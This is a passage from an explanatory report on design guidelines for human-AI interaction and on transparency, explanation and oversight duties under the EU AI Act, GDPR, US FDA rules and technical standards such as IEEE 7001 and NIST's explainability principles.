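The team collected 168 recommendations from company guidelines and products, press articles and research papers. Three members sorted them into 35 ideas. They discarded those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven members then looked for examples of these in 13 products. They merged or dropped those with few examples, and split one that combined several instructions.

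Some of the rules the team removed matter a great deal for semi-autonomous systems. The list had separate rules to tell users when to take control and to fall back on a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and decided that "scope services when in doubt" covered both. But the products were mostly email filters, photo organisers, shopping sites and similar software, whose users rarely have to take over quickly. A team examining cars or ships would probably have kept both rules. The team also dropped advice to be especially cautious at first, which it considered important but hard to observe in an interface.

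### The test with 49 practitioners

Amershi and colleagues then asked 49 people who worked in or studied interface design to examine 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories. For each rule, participants either looked for places where the product followed or broke it, or explained why it did not apply. They also rated how clear the rule was.

After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 responses remained. Participants found 313 cases of products following a rule and 277 of products breaking one. Another 89 responses were neutral, and in the remaining 106 the participant said the rule did not apply. Each rule appeared in at least nine of the ten categories.

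Participants found the rules on social norms and bias the least clear. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another objected that such an app treated every user as healthy and offered no way to set a walking speed. The team reworded nine of the rules, and most of a panel of 11 other experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

The test measured whether the rules were relevant and clear. It counted both following and breaking a rule as evidence of relevance, so a harmful rule could have scored as well as a helpful one. The rule on explanations was among those that products broke most often, and Amershi and colleagues took this as a sign that designers were neglecting something important. However, the experiments on overreliance suggest that many of the explanations they might add would lead users to accept more wrong answers.

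### Comparing products that follow and break the rules

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran a separate online experiment for each rule. Participants read descriptions of two fictional office programs that differed only in whether they followed the rule. In one experiment, one presentation coach was described as giving feedback on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, and the other only as improving the user's style. Participants rated each program and chose the one they would rather use.

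Two experiments failed because participants did not see the difference the researchers intended. In the other 16 experiments, 904 of 1,043 participants (87%) preferred the program that followed the rule. The share ranged from 61% for the rule about showing relevant information to 98% for the rule about explanations.

Some of the comparisons were one-sided. To test whether users should be able to call up a feature easily, the researchers gave one program a button for design suggestions and left it out of the other. The button had no stated drawback, so, unsurprisingly, 97% of participants preferred the program with it.

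The results are more informative where following a rule had a drawback. One program defined acronyms by their meaning at the user's workplace, and the other used a standard dictionary list. The dictionary appealed to 39% of participants. Some wanted to see every possible meaning, and others feared mistakes or worried about which files the program had read. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), which analyses the same experiments, warns that people may also feel limited by a program that learns from their behaviour.

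One of the failed experiments tested the rule that a system should make clear how well it works, by comparing "Here are designs you might like" with "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the program worked. Yet in the earlier test, a practitioner had rated the phrase "we think you'll like" in a music app as a clear application of this rule. So designers can believe they have warned users about errors when most users have not noticed a warning.

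The experiment on explanations told participants that an explanation was available but never showed them one. Being told this accounted for about 14% of the variation in their trust ratings, so trust rose even though participants learned nothing about why the program behaved as it did. Li and colleagues warn that such a feature can make people trust a system too much.

Nobody in these experiments used a program or completed a task. The researchers described some programs as working well "most of the time" and others only "sometimes", but this rarely changed the effect of following a rule. They concede that reading a sentence about errors could not replace experiencing them. Microsoft calls the rules "evidence-based best practices" on its web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. There is good evidence that people like most of the rules in written descriptions, but it does not show that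 people catch more errors or make better decisions when a product follows them.

### Google, Apple and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society

Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) came out in the same month as Microsoft's list, and Apple's machine-learning guidelines followed in June. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counted 113 guidelines from Google and 59 from Apple. Of the three companies, only Microsoft had explained in detail how it developed and tested its list.

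Google's guidebook covers product development from choosing a user's problem to handling errors. It draws on the experience of over a hundred Google employees, along with outside experts and academic research. It has much more advice than the other two on the model itself, including its training data. Microsoft devoted nearly 40% of its list to users' expectations and mental models.

Apple divides its advice into inputs, such as feedback and corrections, and outputs, such as mistakes and confidence. It cites no research or data and seems to rely on the company's own design experience. Only Apple has rules on calibration, in which a product adjusts itself to a new user. Under these rules, apps should ask people to go through calibration no more than once and let them cancel at any time.

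The HFES recommendations are stricter and address developers and lawmakers as well as designers. Four of the 11 apply to all AI. Under these, developers should label AI output and name its sources, expose and eliminate bias, and accept liability for how their systems perform. They should also mark invented events as "fiction" or "fake", and the law should treat failure to do so as fraud.

The other seven apply where a system could endanger people. Such a system must explain its actions, show its current state, alert operators in time and revert to a safe state when it fails. Developers must test it with representative users, train its operators and retrain them after every software update. If it works without an operator, it must also pass certification. HFES would require developers to share accident data with government agencies, which might help fill the gaps in US crash figures for partly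 automated cars.

### Shneiderman's case for high automation and high control

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can give people a great deal of control over a highly automated system. He objects to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation because they imply that more automation always means less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes instead.

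One of his examples is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the user sees the picture before taking it, can tap a different focus point and can edit the result. To achieve this in other products, he recommends a continuous display of the user's work, quick, reversible actions, and feedback on progress and completion.

Shneiderman does not recommend combining high automation with high human control in every case. An airbag has to act before anyone could decide, and people who play the piano generally want to do it themselves. Either can also be excessive. He gives the 737 MAX's flight-control function as an example of too much automation. A device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car is a remedy for too much human control.

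The camera shows that high automation and human control can be combined, but its user sees each result immediately and can usually take another picture. Combining them is harder in a supervised car. The driver can in principle brake or steer at any moment, but may not notice in time that they need to. Shneiderman judged that the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but not enough human control, and set 2040 as the target for achieving both.

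Another of Shneiderman's examples suggests that the axes are not fully independent. In a simple pump for pain medicine, patients control the size and frequency of their doses within safety limits. In the version he prefers, patients can ask for more, but software chooses the dose. This may be safer, but patients no longer make that decision. The claim that a design can be high on both axes is more convincing if it means that people can control the result while a machine takes over some of the steps. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, and without these it is hard to test whether a design is high on both.

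### Where the collections conflict

| Collection | Control | Display transparency | Explanation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Easy to start, dismiss and correct, with overall settings | What the system can do, how well, and what has changed | Users can find out why it acted | No rule |
| Google PAIR | A balance between automation and user control | Help users form a mental model | A chapter on explainability and trust | Evaluate the data and the model |
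| Apple | Feedback, corrections and calibration that people can cancel | Confidence and limitations | Show what a result is based on | No section |
| HFES | Timely alerts, override and a safe fallback | Live mode, assessment, data quality and confidence | Reasons for each action in safety-critical work | Realistic tests with representative users in safety-critical work |
| Shneiderman | Reversible actions and goals that users can revise | Continuous display, feedback and progress | Leaves detailed rules to others | Rigorous tests, then monitoring in use |
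| Main conflict | Whether automation reduces control | General accuracy or reliability right now | On request or for every action | Optional or required |

Most of these conflicts arise because the guidelines were written for different products. Someone using a photo organiser may need to be told only once that it makes mistakes, while a driver needs to know immediately when glare blinds the car's cameras. Similarly, a nurse may need a reason for every suggested dose, but a listener would find a reason for every suggested song tiresome.

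HFES's rule about retraining is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's advice to learn from each user. If every change in what a system has learned counted as an update, its operators would never finish their training. A safety-critical system should therefore probably not learn from its operators while it is running, and developers should collect changes into occasional releases that they can test and teach to operators.

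Shneiderman and Google disagree less about control than his criticism suggests. He faults Google for telling designers to weigh "automation vs. augmentation", where augmentation means helping a person do the task. But he also quotes Google's view that the two can work together when designers combine them well.

### Collections for generative AI and agents

The 2019 collections assume that a system mostly sorts, predicts or recommends. Generative AI produces something new, which may differ each time. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that this makes some older rules hard to apply. For example, Google has designers weigh false positives against false negatives, but a draft letter doesn't fit either category. Microsoft's rule to make clear what a system can do is hard to follow when even the system's developers keep discovering new abilities.

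Weisz and colleagues, who worked at IBM, proposed six principles with four strategies each. Three principles adapt older advice on responsible design, mental models and appropriate trust. The other three are new:

- **Generative variability:** help users handle several different outputs. An office agent could write three versions of a proposal and highlight how they differ.
- **Co-creation:** let users influence the process, for example by improving their instructions or by editing the draft alongside the AI.
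- **Imperfection:** help users find and fix output that isn't what they wanted.

The last principle covers both flaws, such as made-up facts, and mismatches between what a user wants, what they type and what they get. Better models can remove the flaws, but some mismatches will remain. For example, a manager who asks for "a firm reply" to a supplier may get a well-written refusal when they wanted a counter-offer.

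One strategy is to slow users down at important decisions so that they don't accept output uncritically. The carbohydrate experiment showed that this can reduce overreliance without making people much more accurate. Weisz and colleagues also suggest that explanations matter less when someone only wants a good result. This is reasonable for a picture, but the reader of a generated contract still needs to know where its terms came from.

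Eighteen practitioners at IBM tested the principles much as Microsoft had tested its list. They looked for examples in nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and Midjourney, and rated the principles for relevance and clarity. Two product teams then used the principles in their own work and found them helpful for generating ideas and evaluating designs. This shows that teams can use the principles, but not that the principles improved their products.

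The older collections have also changed. Google presented an updated guidebook in *People-centered AI*, a session on generative products. Apple now has a separate page of generative AI guidelines. Google's newer principles, reproduced in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), begin with choosing the right level of user autonomy. Under this principle, designers should find out which tasks people are willing to delegate, how they can steer the AI and when to leave a task entirely to them.

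Companies have also begun to write rules for agents. In its in-house guidelines, Basis tells designers to let users pause or adjust high-stakes tasks, have the AI consult the user when something is ambiguous, and always give the user a way out. A pause button, like undo, helps only users who notice the mistake.

### How design teams use guidelines

There is little evidence about what design teams do with these collections. According to Google's *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, more than 250,000 people used the first edition of the guidebook in two years. That shows demand for advice, but not which recommendations ended up in products. Microsoft offers a workbook in which teams choose the rules that suit their product and decide how to apply them.

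Some of the studies that Weisz and colleagues review found that guidelines helped teams from several professions improve products or deal with ethical problems. Others found that guidelines were incomplete and hard to put into practice, and that people could ignore them without consequences. Madaio and colleagues concluded that a company would adopt a process for making AI fair only if its leaders made fairness a priority, as they had with security and privacy.

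In an older study, Cappel and Huang checked the websites of 500 companies against 11 general design guidelines and found that the average site followed only 5.5. AI systems may follow their guidelines no more closely, particularly where a guideline is harder to check than the layout of a web page.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that the rules are too general. "Make clear why the system did what it did" applies equally to a music app and a surgical robot, and doesn't tell the designer of either how much to explain. Amershi and colleagues accept that cars, surgery and finance may need their own rules, and that some of their rules fit poorly where there is no screen. The defence of a general list is that it gives a team a starting point to which they can add detail. That defence is reasonable for consumer software, where mistakes usually do little harm. A carmaker, however, would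 find no separate rule in Microsoft's list about handing control back to the driver.

The collections also contain little guidance on trade-offs. Microsoft's team deliberately wrote each rule so that a designer could check it separately, which leaves open what to do when two rules conflict. Amershi and colleagues give the example of a complex model that learns well from users but makes it hard to tell them what effect their actions will have. Li and colleagues found another conflict when they described an email program that held back notifications while the user was busy. Some participants felt more in control, and others felt less.

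Li and colleagues suggest adding a setting to such features so that people can choose. That works for matters of taste, but drivers shouldn't have to decide how many false alarms are worth one detected hazard. Designers have to decide this from data on how often false alarms and hazards occur and how much harm each does.

Li and colleagues respond to the complaint that the guidelines are untested by arguing that many of the rules already have a body of research behind them. But that research does not always support the rules. Results on explanations and confidence displays, for example, are mixed. A better test would give people two working versions of a product, include some wrong outputs, and count how many of these errors people catch. Kulesza and colleagues came closer to this by comparing EluciDebug with a version without explanations, and they found complications that a preference survey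 would have missed.

Interface designers also have limited power over how an AI system behaves. Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft left out advice that developers must apply when they build the model, including Horvitz's principle of weighing the costs and benefits of an action. They argue that designers can still make errors less harmful, for instance by showing several options until the model is accurate enough to act alone. Google's advice on training data and HFES's proposed liability for developers go further, because they apply to people who can change the system.

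Agents make cooperation between designers and engineers more important. Google Cloud describes an agent that pays a supplier and then crashes before it updates the accounts. The company recommends that engineers group such steps so that the software can reverse them together. A designer can add an undo button, but it will work only if engineers have built the underlying systems to reverse the action.

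## Transparency and explanation required by law and technical standards

The European Union and the United States have made some of the advice in voluntary guidelines compulsory. Their laws require different information for different people. Suppose a company uses the office agent to rank job applicants. The company needs to know what the agent can do, and the manager who supervises it needs to be able to interpret and overrule its rankings. An applicant who gets messages from the agent should know that no person is writing them, and rejected applicants may want to know why they were rejected.

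The EU's AI Act has a separate article for each of these four audiences. Under the Act, the provider is the business that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, adds a right for people subject to fully automated decisions.

| Who must be informed | What they must get | Rule | Applies from |
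|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, limits and upkeep | AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| The overseer | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| People who deal with an AI system or see certain AI-made content | Notice that it is AI | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
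| People affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Unsettled |
| People subject to a fully automated decision | How the system used their data to reach the result | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 |

### Later dates for high-risk systems

Articles 13 and 14 cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. The new deadline is earlier for stand-alone systems in listed areas, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. It is later for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

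The amendment also exempts from the Act any high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the instructions or oversight features that a tool launched a month later would need.

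### What the deployer must know

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also describe risks from foreseeable misuse, the oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs. Where appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

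For an applicant-ranking agent, this could mean a warning that its rankings are less accurate for CVs translated from another language. Omissions of this kind can be serious. Ford's manual, for example, did not tell drivers that their cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when they were driving above 65 mph.

Instructions must also list any changes to the system and its performance that the provider had planned when it first checked that the system complied. This requirement suits software with scheduled updates but is harder to apply to a system that learns from each user, like the email sorter. The provider can describe how such a system learns, but can't list in advance what it will learn.

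The requirements to be "concise" and "complete" are also in tension, as they are in explanatory debugging, and Article 13 does not prioritise either. A provider worried about liability will probably favour completeness, so the manager who uses the rankings may never find the warning about translated CVs. The instructions go to the company, so someone there also has to pass the relevant parts on to the manager.

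### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, is mainly a rule about interfaces. It requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. For an agent that pays suppliers, a safe state would mean finishing or reversing any payment it had begun.

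The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is one of the weaker parts of the article because awareness alone does little. The Python programmers who supervised a coding agent missed most of its hidden defects despite a warning. A provider could satisfy the wording with a notice about overreliance, but a design that made wrong output easier to catch would do more for the people the Act is meant to protect.

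A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The word "separately" matters because a second opinion is most useful when it is independent, which is also true when a person checks a tool. Two checkers who would each accept a wrong match 20% of the time would both accept it only 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if the second always followed the first. Even checkers who work in separate rooms are not fully independent, because both start from the match the system proposed.

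Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. A provider can therefore show that its system has a stop button and an override without showing that anyone uses them in time. Testing systems with distracted operators, as the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends, would show whether operators do.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus left most of it alone. As the European Commission's *Article 50* sets out, it contains four main duties:

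- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories by physical traits.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

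People must get this information no later than their first contact with the system or content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The machine-readable mark required by the second duty helps a platform's software recognise an AI-generated video, but viewers can't see it. The Commission therefore says that deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to meet the fourth duty and must add a label that people can see or hear.

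The Commission has also written guidelines on how to interpret the article. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act* (2026), an AI agent that interacts directly with a person must disclose both that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Neither a label such as "assistant" nor a line in the terms of service is enough. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will interact with a person or another program, the agent must disclose itself wherever it might interact with a person.

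When the office agent emails a supplier by itself, it should therefore say that it is an AI agent acting for the company. The duty covers only direct interaction, so it probably doesn't apply if the agent drafts the email and the manager reads and sends it. That distinction makes sense if the manager checks the draft, but if the manager approves every draft unread, the supplier gets no more human attention than if the agent had sent the email by itself.

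The exception for published text is stricter. Publishers don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission requires the review to examine the substance of the text, so a spelling check doesn't count.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission approved the draft text on 20 July 2026 but said it would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The duties themselves still took effect in August.

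### The code of practice on marking and labelling

A voluntary code helps companies follow the rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 organisations and other stakeholders, according to *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, and the Commission's list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

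The code generally requires two marking techniques because no single one is reliable enough. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that shows where it came from. The other is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content. Metadata is easy to read but disappears if someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark can survive copying. Signatories must also offer tools for detecting their marks, and they have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies.

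Plain text is the hardest content to mark because it can't carry metadata once someone pastes it elsewhere. Faegre Drinker notes that robust methods for marking text remain limited. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from Claude. Providers whose systems were already on the market had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to meet the marking requirement.

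Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance, but authorities can still investigate whether a signatory does what it promised. The code covers only marking and labelling, so a company that wants to know how its chatbot should tell users that it is an AI has to use the guidelines.

### A credit score in the EU Court of Justice

EU privacy law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A notice that a system is AI doesn't provide this, because it doesn't explain why a person was refused. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the phrase in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

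In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. According to the judgment, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

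CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided the agency had already told her enough. She went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

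The agency could not avoid the question by saying that the phone company had made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, as the GDPR allows. They can't do either effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but a company can't refuse to explain a system just because it is complicated.

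Most explanations in experiments on AI advice have a different purpose, which is to help someone decide whether to accept an answer. The finding that explanations can increase overreliance is therefore a poor argument against giving them to rejected customers, who already have good reason to look for a mistake.

### What an adequate explanation of a score would contain

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum information CK would need: the personal data used, the formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU did not adopt this list. It suggested instead that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

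An invented score shows how that might work. The agency adds points for age, district and time at the current address, and a customer needs 60 for a contract. One customer gets 20 points for her age, 15 for her district and 10 because she moved within the past year, for a total of 45. The agency could tell her:

- which three facts it used, and what it has on record for each
- that she scored 45 and needed 60
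- that three years at the same address would have earned her 25 points instead of 10, which would have been enough

She can now check whether the agency has the right moving date. If she has lived there for six years, she has a strong case. She can also object that her district doesn't show whether she pays her bills. The formula would have contained the same facts, but she would have had to work out for herself which of them lost her the contract.

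A what-if explanation is short when the model uses three factors, but a model with 300 factors has many possible what-if explanations, and the agency could choose ones that make the score look reasonable. It might mention the customer's recent move but leave out that living in another district would also have changed the result. Listing the factors that counted most, with at least one change that the customer could check or dispute, would reduce that risk.

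CK also couldn't tell from the explanation whether it was true. She had good reason to worry, since the score she received contradicted the one the phone operator had used. The CJEU said the agency would have to explain any such difference. The Vienna court's expert wanted to go further by giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation against other cases. However, that list would contain other people's data.

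Under a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that such a blanket exclusion is not allowed.

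This is a reasonable compromise, because an official can test the system on many people's records without showing those records to the customer. But it works only if the authority has the time and expertise. CK had already spent years in litigation over a contract worth €10 a month, and few people would do the same.

### Explanations when a person makes the decision

The GDPR right generally covers decisions made by automation alone. An employer could therefore argue that it doesn't apply when a manager looks at the agent's ranking and then rejects an applicant. Article 86 of the AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 86*, is broader because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, which can include decisions by a person. The applicant can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision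 were.

An adequate answer would have to explain what the manager did as well as what the agent did. For example, the employer might say that the agent ranked the applicant 41st of 60 because the CV showed no management experience, and that the manager interviewed only the top ten. The applicant would then know that nobody had read the CV, which may be the most useful fact for someone who wants to object.

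AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR's and covers only high-risk systems. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. This criticism is fair for fully automated credit scoring, where Article 86 adds little, but less convincing for hiring, where a person usually makes the final decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

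It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article appears to have applied since August 2026, because it is not in any of the three sections of the Act that the Digital Omnibus delayed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that class a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before December 2027, though an applicant could reply that lawmakers would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

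### US rules for software that advises clinicians

US medical-device law uses a professional's ability to check the advice as a test of whether software needs regulation. Under an amendment that Congress passed in 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so it doesn't need to go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

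- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends an antibiotic could meet the last condition by showing the treatment guideline it followed, the patient's kidney results, and a notice that the record contains no information on allergies. The doctor could check each of these. If the program showed only "Recommended: drug A, 92%", the doctor would have nothing to review.

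The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic, underlying data and test results in plain language. The 2022 version also stated that clinicians can't independently review the basis for advice when a decision is urgent. Endsley prefers live displays to explanations for fast decisions because of the same concern about time.

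In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that recommends a single option. The 2022 guidance had generally treated such software as a device because it gave the clinician a directive rather than options to consider. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't need to pad a list with poor alternatives. But a single recommendation is the format most likely to anchor the clinician's judgment, so more now depends on the clinician's own review.

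The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, but it doesn't require them to do so. Radiologists who saw an AI's estimates beside the X-rays they were reading could compare the two, but their readings didn't improve on average. Software that meets the law's conditions also avoids FDA review, which might have revealed errors in its stated basis.

In January 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published a separate rule, HTI-1, for developers who want federal certification for their electronic health record software. From 2025 they had to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data, known risks, and tests of its accuracy and fairness. This requirement resembles Article 13, but the information is available inside the software that clinicians use.

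In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on developers. Without a federal rule, a hospital would have to get the same facts through its contract with the developer, which a large hospital chain could probably do more easily than a small clinic.

### How standards make transparency testable

Laws use phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" without defining how to measure transparency. Technical standards are meant to turn such phrases into testable requirements.

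IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, grades the transparency of autonomous systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped develop the standard, describe it in *IEEE P7001*. A system gets a separate grade for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table applies the scale for users to a hypothetical version of the office agent.

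| Level | What users get | Does the agent provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information on how the system behaves, with example situations | Yes, in an online guide |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Yes, in a practice mailbox |
| 3 | A brief explanation of its latest action, on request | Yes, through a "Why?" button |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a given situation | No |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | No |

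The agent reaches level 3 for users. If it keeps no record of its actions, it would get level 0 for accident investigators, who would have nothing to examine after a wrong payment. Separate grades are useful because an average would hide this problem. A buyer can set a target for each audience, such as level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, and check whether the product meets it.

The grades mostly record which features a system has. Two agents could reach level 3 because they have a "Why?" button, even if one gives the real reason and the other gives a plausible invented one. A higher level is not necessarily better, since a driver or a busy operator might find continuous explanation distracting.

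The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the quality of explanations more directly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out four requirements for a system:

- **Explanation:** it gives evidence or reasons for its output.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
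- **Knowledge limits:** the system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can meet some of these principles and fail others. If the office agent holds an invoice because of the supplier's country but tells the manager that the amount looked unusual, its explanation is meaningful but inaccurate. NIST also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so an agent could correctly describe the bad rule that led it to a wrong answer. NIST illustrates knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should report that it can't find a bird, rather than name a species.

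NIST doesn't set pass marks, but a company can build a test from each principle. To test knowledge limits, it could give the agent 100 invoices in a language it was not designed for and count how many it declines to handle. To test whether explanations are meaningful, it could ask managers to predict what the agent will do with the next invoice. Explanation accuracy is the hardest to test, but the company could change one fact and run the agent again, as with the universities on the CVs.

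International standards mainly help organisations decide what to document. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) classifies the information that different audiences may need about an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for explaining models and their output. Neither standard specifies how much explanation a particular manager or patient needs.

European standards will have more legal force, because providers who follow a standard that the EU has officially recognised for the AI Act are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council cited the lateness of such standards as one reason for delaying the high-risk duties. What Articles 13 and 14 mean in practice will depend largely on whether the finished standards require tests with people or only a list of features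 and documents.

### Whether people read and understand disclosures

Most disclosure laws rely on people to read what they receive, but older evidence suggests that many do not. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018), 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

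Real customers behave in much the same way. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Few people had any reason to study these long contracts, so the results mainly suggest that people may not read documents such as the instructions under Article 13. A rejected applicant who has asked for an explanation is far more likely to read it.

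People notice a short, well-timed disclosure, and it can change what they do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold about as much as skilled human staff. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought the chatbot that identified itself knew less and had less empathy, although it was the same program.

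This result partly supports the law, because customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a machine. It also explains why a company might make the notice easy to miss. But it doesn't show that customers made better decisions, since the notice contained no information about whether the loan suited them.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a similar penalty in 13 newer experiments, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. A company that discloses its use of AI can therefore be at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory and enforcing it.

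In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but didn't remove it, even among people who believed the warning. Viewers may therefore still think worse of the person shown in a deepfake when it is labelled as fake.

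Labelling some content can also make the rest look more trustworthy. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people were more likely to believe false headlines without them. The same could happen with AI labels. People who want to deceive others are the least likely to follow the EU's code, and their unlabelled fakes may look more convincing as honest companies' labelling improves.

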